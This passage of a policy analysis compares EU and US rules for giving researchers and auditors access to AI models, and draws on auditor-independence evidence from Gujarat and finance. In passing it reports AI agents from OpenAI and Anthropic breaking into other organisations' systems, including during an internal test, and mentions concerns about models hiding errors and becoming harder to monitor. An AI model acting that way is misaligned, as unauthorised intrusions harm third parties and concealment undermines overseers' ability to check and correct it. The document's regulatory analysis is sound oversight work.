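Klinger and colleagues argue that researchers should keep applying and not give up on the law. They say no major industry, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, tobacco and fossil fuels, has had to give researchers this kind of access before. Companies in other industries do open their records to auditors, as Raji and colleagues showed, but a right for researchers who choose their own questions is much rarer. Klinger and both colleagues belong to the project that tracks the applications, so they have a stake in the law's success. But they are right that Coordinators need strong applications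 to establish how the law works, and good cases if platforms challenge them in court.

The record on public data partly supports this defence. Within a year, TikTok's acceptance rate more than doubled and YouTube's nearly doubled. But TikTok was under formal investigation during that period, so time alone may not explain the change. At X, access remained poor enough for the Commission to impose a fine more than two years after the duty began.

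Delays also matter more for some research than for other research. A historian of the Romanian election can still use TikTok's records in 2028, but an electoral authority needs to know before polling day whether hidden advertising is influencing voters. The coordinator has 80 working days to make its first decision, which is longer than most election campaigns.

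## Can the EU's platform rule be applied to AI developers?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought a generative AI service under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act for the first time. From January 2027 vetted researchers can request data about that service, but they have no right to test OpenAI's models. The EU's AI Act allows much deeper access to the labs, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints.

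### The designation of ChatGPT

According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months ending 30 September 2026.

ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before the Commission acted. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an average of 120.4 million users for the six months to September 2025. Lawyers had disagreed about whether an AI assistant could be a search engine, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* recounts. The Commission settled on the term "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest it, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation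 Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and given OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must then assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and open internal data to vetted researchers. OpenAI's EU company is Irish, so the Irish regulator will probably decide on researchers' applications for data. If it takes the full 80 working days, a team that applies in early January will wait until late April for an answer.

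Researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Before an election, for instance, they could request figures on how often it cited each news site in answers about the candidates, and ask what OpenAI did when it found errors. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect researchers to study how ChatGPT affects publishers, the question AlgorithmWatch has raised about Google.

The separate right to public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social media, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user. It is unclear whether the answers to a researcher's own questions count as publicly accessible data. If they did, the Commission's ruling that X cannot forbid eligible researchers from scraping might also protect researchers who send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions.

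OpenAI must also publish a repository of the ads it shows, and anyone can read it without applying. It began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply hints about the conversations in which they want their ads to appear, and Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish these hints with each ad. The public could then see whether a company had asked to advertise in conversations where people describe their symptoms. OpenAI may object that the law requires it to disclose how advertisers target groups of people, but not how they target topics of conversation.

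### Does ordinary chat count?

Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so more than half of its use could fall outside the rule. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives an example from Politico's reporting: the Digital Services Act should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

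There are two main arguments for including chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and its "related systems", and see a case for treating chat as one of these. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model answering from memory does the same job as a search engine, because its training compressed much of the internet into its weights.

The argument that chat is a system related to the search service looks stronger than the argument that chat is itself a search engine. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that searches "in principle, all websites", and a model that answers from memory does not search any. To count chat as a related system, the Commission would only have to accept that it contributes to the search service's risks. That is plausible, because a voter can get a list of candidates from a web search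 and ask in the next message which one to choose.

If chat counts, researchers could ask what ChatGPT told voters in such conversations, although access to the logs would raise serious privacy problems. If chat does not count, they might see the list of candidates but not the advice that followed. The Commission could have avoided some of this uncertainty by also classifying ChatGPT as an online platform. But platforms have legal protection for material their users upload, and Stan notes that the label would have implied that a model's output was someone else's content.

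### What the platform rule leaves out

The university team in the invented case would gain little from the designation, even if chat counted, because an unreleased model is not yet part of the service. OpenAI must assess the risks of major new features before it launches them, so the team might eventually obtain records of those assessments, but it could not run its own.

Article 40 might also not cover a model's weights. It gives researchers a right to data, and OpenAI could argue that weights are the product itself, not data about a service. Even if a regulator rejected that argument, researchers would still need computing power and a right to run experiments, neither of which Article 40 provides.

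The EU rule's threshold is based on how many users a service has rather than on its capabilities. This protects start-ups from a heavy burden, but it can leave out an incumbent that sells mainly to businesses. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to the rule's data-access duties, and researchers cannot use them to request data about Claude.

The law's list of risks was written for online services. The list includes public security, and a lawyer might argue that this covers the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in happened during an internal test, not through a service OpenAI offered to the public.

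In *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), Pierri and colleagues propose extending the law to large language models such as ChatGPT and Grok. Lorente and Gardhouse propose making ChatGPT meet the duties of both a search engine and a platform. Either change would let researchers request data about more of what chatbots do. Legislators would also have to change Article 40 to let researchers test the models directly.

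### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, including those with few users. Its heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". The phrase covers dangers such as people losing control of a model or using one to build a weapon, and it has a different meaning in the Digital Services Act.

Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if those documents were not enough to check compliance or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

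The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include model weights, and according to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules explicitly mentioned weights and hosting infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says the final rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, also cover how experts are selected and how confidential information is protected.

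Outside experts have some influence over these powers through a scientific panel. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel's rules, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, require members to be independent of every AI provider and allow the Commission to pay them for tasks the AI Office requests.

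These powers allow deeper access than Article 40 does, but they serve the regulator. The university team cannot order an evaluation, set its questions or insist on seeing the results. A member of the panel might persuade the AI Office to investigate how models hide errors, but the office would decide whether to do so.

### External evaluators under the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives independent researchers and evaluators more access. It is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it have to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

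Under that chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none. After release, they should also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and should not retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly.

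This is the closest the EU comes to a safe harbour for AI research. But each company assesses applicants under its own published criteria, and the testing concerns systemic risks. Unlike an applicant under Article 40, a researcher whom the company turns down has no regulator to decide the application.

The code also does not specify the depth of access. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches best practice to black-box access, the state of the art to grey-box access and more innovative approaches to white-box access. A company could therefore offer black-box access and call it appropriate, unless the AI Office insisted on more.

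### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than thirty companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

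In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November the Office had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

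Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". So four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not announced an evaluation or a fine for either company.

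An investigation would also test the limits of the AI Act. The Act exempts research activities, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the legal experts are right, even the regulator might struggle to examine the unreleased model that the university team wanted to study.

The Commission also has to check the answers it receives. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The lead scientific adviser whom the AI Office has appointed to support its testing cannot check thirty companies alone.

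### Article 40 rewritten for AI models

A right for researchers to test models would combine the procedure of the Digital Services Act with the scope of the AI Act. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical version of that right, not the text of any bill. It draws on those two laws, the three access levels and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators.

| Clause | Article 40, for internal platform data | A version for AI models |
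|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU | Developers of models with systemic risk under the AI Act, regardless of user numbers |
| Who qualifies | Researchers at a research organisation who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding | The same researchers, if no frontier developer employs them or pays for the project |
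| What they can request | Data the platform holds | Queries to a model with and without safeguards, plus logs and test reports; internal signals, retraining or weights if the question requires them |
| For what purpose | To understand systemic risks in the EU and judge what platforms do about them | The same, with the AI Act's systemic risks added |
| Who decides | The Digital Services Coordinator where the platform has its EU base | The AI Office, with advice from the scientific panel |
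| How the company can object | It asks for a change within 15 days and offers an alternative | The same, but the alternative must still answer the research question |
| Where the work is done | On the researchers' own systems or in a secure environment | Through an interface for shallow access; at a secure site for internal activity and weights |
| What researchers publish | Their results, free of charge, with personal data protected | Their results, methods and level of access; the AI Office can delay dangerous details for a fixed time |

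The clause on who qualifies would be hard to write. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for a lab or used its free credits. A ban on every past connection would exclude too many of them, so the version above bars only people whom a lab currently employs or is paying for the project. The clause would also have to treat free queries provided under the law as a right rather than payment, or every successful applicant would stop counting as independent.

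Article 40's timetable would also often be too slow for testing unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was about three months ahead of the best one it sold. The regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application, so a team that applied to test an unreleased model could find it already on sale by the time the decision arrived. The AI Office could instead vet researchers once, with approval lasting a year or two, and then decide within days which model they may test.

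Letting the AI Office make every decision might also be unwise. Researchers would give the office evidence that its own staff had no time to collect, but it might be reluctant to approve a study of whether it had enforced the AI Act properly. A right to appeal to a court or another regulator would help.

The purpose clause would largely determine who besides the regulator benefits. The university team's question about hidden errors fits the AI Act's concern with losing control of models. A study of how often several systems make mistakes in patient records might not fit either law's list of systemic risks, although the hospital and the start-up competing for its business need that information. Legislators could add reliability in important uses, such as health care, to the list and limit those studies to black-box access, which is usually enough to measure error rates.

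## What do American laws and bills require?

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to undergo an outside audit, starting in January 2028. California and New York only require these companies to publish information about their safety work. A bill in Congress would create a stronger national audit but override the rules of all three states. None of these measures gives independent researchers the right to examine a model.

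### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

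The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, notes that this description is a policy commitment the company writes for itself, not a duty to undergo an audit.

A developer's commitment to use outside evaluators still has some force, because California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, it breaks the law by skipping the test. A company that promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate" has much more discretion over whether to involve them. In either case, the law does not provide for inspectors to check compliance.

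### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 adds that check. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

An Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every "large frontier developer" to hire a third party to audit it each year. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company cannot avoid the audits by moving its AI lab into a small subsidiary.

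The computing threshold leaves a larger gap, because the framework has to cover only models above it. One such model would bring Anthropic under the Act, but the auditor would not have to check how the company handled its models below the threshold, which included most of its 2026 releases.

Under the enacted text, the audit covers the framework, the reports a developer publishes with each new model, its public statements about catastrophic risk, and the summaries it sends the state about risks from models it uses internally. The auditor need not examine the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Both law firms describe the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole Act.

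The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. A company whose framework requires only one day of testing before a model's release could pass the audit by testing for one day.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. The text does not mention staff, computer systems or the model itself. An auditor could ask for the records of a test for hidden errors, but the developer might refuse to let the auditor rerun the test, arguing that a compliance audit needs only the records.

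To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. The Act does not require these restrictions to be proportionate.

Employees may hesitate to help the auditor because the Act does not protect them for reporting concerns to outside auditors or evaluators, such as METR. It protects safety staff only when they report dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company.

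The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

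### What Illinois publishes and punishes

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

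State officials receive the same redacted copy as everyone else, and the Act gives them no procedure for challenging a redaction. They might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine equals about forty minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The punishable acts include failing to have an independent audit but not refusing an auditor's request for documents. To punish a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that the obstructed audit did not count as an audit.

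Developers must register with the state from January 2027. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, and a company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029. By then, companies may have replaced some of the models the reports cover.

### California's rules for auditors

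In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who assess AI systems. Neither requires a developer to hire them.

The first, SB 813, became much weaker on its way through the legislature, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. In injury lawsuits, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The final law contains neither provision. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. Working groups will advise the agency on standards, and each organisation it designates will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

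The second law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. A university team that tests how a model behaves probably would not have to register, but researchers who check a company's internal controls against state law might.

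Registered auditors must avoid ties that would impair their objectivity, and they may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not mention that ban. Auditors give their reports to the company they audited. The public can look up auditors and report misconduct.

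The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 orders a study of licensing.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). The bill turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

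A developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations enters the lower of the bill's two tiers if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, but the bill would also give the auditor a right to see staff and systems.

Developers enter the upper tier with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike the annual auditor, it would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. The bill gives it considerable powers:

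- It gets prompt access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose only narrowly tailored restrictions, and the report must describe any material limits on access.
- It reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit what officials receive.
- If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

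Officials could read the full assessment and review whether the developer had removed too much from the public version. The bill is less clear about the annual audit. One clause gives officials a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of any document it redacts.

A developer that breaks the rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Withholding records from a verification organisation for a month could therefore cost about $30 million, ten times Illinois's highest fine for a single violation.

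Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard may be hard to apply. A verification organisation might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance that the same model helps someone start a pandemic, and two competent organisations could easily disagree.

Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but could not lower it to the level Anthropic recommends. If training keeps getting more efficient, more strong models will fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

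Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses organisations to assess developers rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. Industry resisted the earlier draft. One complaint, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, was about its "aggressive auditing regime".

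### The threat to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at, so "new" apparently doesn't exempt laws already in force. The bill would probably also block the rule for evaluators that Massachusetts senators approved in July.

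The bill expressly covers state rules that make developers open their models, weights or training data for assessments of catastrophic risk, so a state could not give university researchers a right to test a model for such risks. States could apparently still give them access for other purposes, such as measuring how often a model makes mistakes in patient records. California's register would probably survive because it applies to auditors, not developers.

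The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but sets no end date.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

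The main federal measure is an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. This review could not replace the audit in Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois measure lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include mandatory independent audits.

### What is left for independent researchers

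The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would give researchers more documents to read. Illinois even requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make companies' claims easier to compare, but researchers cannot verify claims about a model they cannot test. Like any member of the public, researchers can also report a serious incident to the state, but officials are required to review only the reports that developers send.

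SB 315 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models in internal use, like the model the university team in the invented case wanted to study. The team could not obtain these summaries because the Act exempts them from freedom of information requests.

The FRONTIER Act might give a few researchers access to a developer, since verification organisations could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. A university lab hired this way would have to follow the same confidentiality rules as the organisation that hired it, and it would not choose the question it investigated.

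The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also discourage companies from sharing models voluntarily. Illinois lets a developer give outsiders an unreleased model for research, development or evaluation without publishing the report that must accompany a release. The bill's corresponding exemption leaves out research, so a cautious company might refuse access to academics whose project was not clearly an evaluation.

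Buyers would learn something from these reports about how well developers manage extreme dangers, but little about everyday quality. Both the Illinois audit and the federal bill concern single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hospital could not use either kind of report to find out how often a system garbles patient records.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | To what | Who chooses them | What the public sees |
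|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York | Nobody by right | Whatever the developer offers | Developer | Safety frameworks and risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 2028 | An auditor | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Nobody new | Nothing new | State designates verification organisations and registers auditors | Register of auditors |
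| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | An auditor | Records, staff and systems needed for the audit | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Bill | A licensed verification organisation | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | Developer, from those the government licenses | Summary and redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions |

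## Who should choose, pay and accredit the evaluators?

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants its contract renewed a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in India changed who assigned, paid and checked auditors, and false reports fell by about 80%. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act would make all of those changes. Some of them would be harder to make for AI, which has few developers, few qualified evaluators and no agreed way to measure many of the risks.

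### Why the client's choice affects the verdict

Suppose an evaluation firm makes $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, it costs the firm $2.5 million on average. A lenient report would lose the firm $10 million in other business if someone exposed it, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so the average cost is $500,000 and the firm is better off financially being lenient.

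Random re-checks could raise the chance of exposure to 20% and the average cost of leniency to $2 million, still less than $2.5 million. If a regulator assigned the firm to the developer instead, a critical report would no longer endanger the contract. The developer might then offer a bribe, and without re-checks any amount above $500,000 would tempt the firm. With both assignment and re-checks, the bribe would have to exceed $2 million.

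Raji and colleagues cite research finding that financial auditors do worse audits when clients seem willing to buy other services from them later. That is a reason to worry about Anthropic's choice of Faculty, whose owner also sells help with using Claude. Clients can also influence the questions an audit covers. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the questions for its own audit, which its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

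### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all came to see the reports as unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

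Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
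- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

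About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected the estimate, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

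The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest report. Honest evaluations of AI models may likewise change little unless a bad result has consequences.

Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state since March 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

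### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, auditors paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

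The experiment is good evidence against relying on accreditation alone. Gujarat already certified its auditors, made them renew their certificates every two years and stopped firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still faked readings, and the regulator barely looked at their reports because it did not trust them.

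AI evaluations are harder to re-check than chimney emissions. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but two evaluators who ask whether a model hides its errors may use different tests and disagree in good faith. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching a re-check, it could reward them for using the official method and discourage them from finding anything new. It would be safer to re-check narrower points, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether running them again gives similar results.

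The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in 2009, far more than the number of organisations able to test a frontier model. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a lab's systems, so changing evaluators every year would waste much of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, such as those of company accounts.

### Rating agencies and the Enron reforms

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payments biased the ratings. In the first, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team with a business role. The second compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and their ratings differed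 more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required clients to pay up front. This made it harder for a client to see its likely rating and pay only if it was good. An AI law could similarly require developers to commit to payment and publication before testing starts. METR's four-company pilot lacked that protection, since any company could leave silently after reading its private report.

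However, rating agencies leave a track record. Borrowers either repay or default, so researchers can compare thousands of ratings with what happened and work out which agency was too generous. An AI evaluator might wrongly clear ten dangerous models and never be found out, because nobody happened to misuse them.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen had earned more from other services to Enron than from the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such services and set up a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that idea, and companies still choose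 and pay their auditors.

The reform shows that a legislature can put a whole profession under supervision. But accountants already had detailed rules for preparing and auditing accounts, which gave the new body something to enforce. Nobody has yet set a standard for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### The audits that platforms buy

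Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms choose and pay their own auditors, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes a late addition to the detailed audit rules, under which the conflict provisions should not exclude firms that have audited the same platform's accounts. This suits the big accounting firms, but a firm that does both kinds of audit could lose both contracts if it offends the platform.

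Auditors sometimes rate the companies that pay them as non-compliant. Pornhub refused again in 2026 to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

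This is encouraging, but the failure was easy to detect. Pornhub had refused openly, so its auditor would have risked looking foolish by passing it. The verdict is weaker evidence of how auditors treat a failure that only they and the client know about. The repeated failure also suggests that a bad report alone does not change a company's conduct.

An independent auditor cannot make up for a law that requires too little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT considers it too narrow to have meaningfully changed how employers behave. CDT also warns that a poorly designed audit system could overlook the most important sources of risk and the harms that affect people most.

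### Four ways to select an evaluator

A law could let developers choose any evaluator, limit them to an accredited list, have a regulator assign the evaluator, or have a public body do the tests.

| | Independence | Skill | Speed | Openness to new evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses freely | Weak, because the developer can replace a critic | Potentially high, but the developer can also hire a weak firm | Fast | Any newcomer can compete, but only if the developer likes it |
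| Developer chooses from an accredited list | Slightly better, though lenient firms on the list can still win more work | The list sets a minimum | Fast once the list exists | Depends on the cost and length of accreditation |
| Regulator assigns | Strong against pressure from the developer | Good if the regulator matches specialists to the task | Slower, unless it assigns them before the model is ready | Good if the regulator reserves some work for newcomers |
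| Public body tests | Strong against the developer, weaker against politicians | Limited by budget and government pay | Fast with permanent access, slow with a backlog | Poor, unless the body hires outside specialists |

The accredited list, which the FRONTIER Act would use for its ongoing assessments, is a modest improvement on free choice because it keeps out incompetent firms. But developers would still choose their own evaluators from the list, as Gujarat's plants did from a certified list. Having a regulator assign evaluators addresses the conflict of interest more directly. The regulator could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from the pooled fees and give each team a two- or three-year term.

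The right choice may also vary with the test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was costly, and risks were uncertain or could hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For devices that emit radio signals, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise them.

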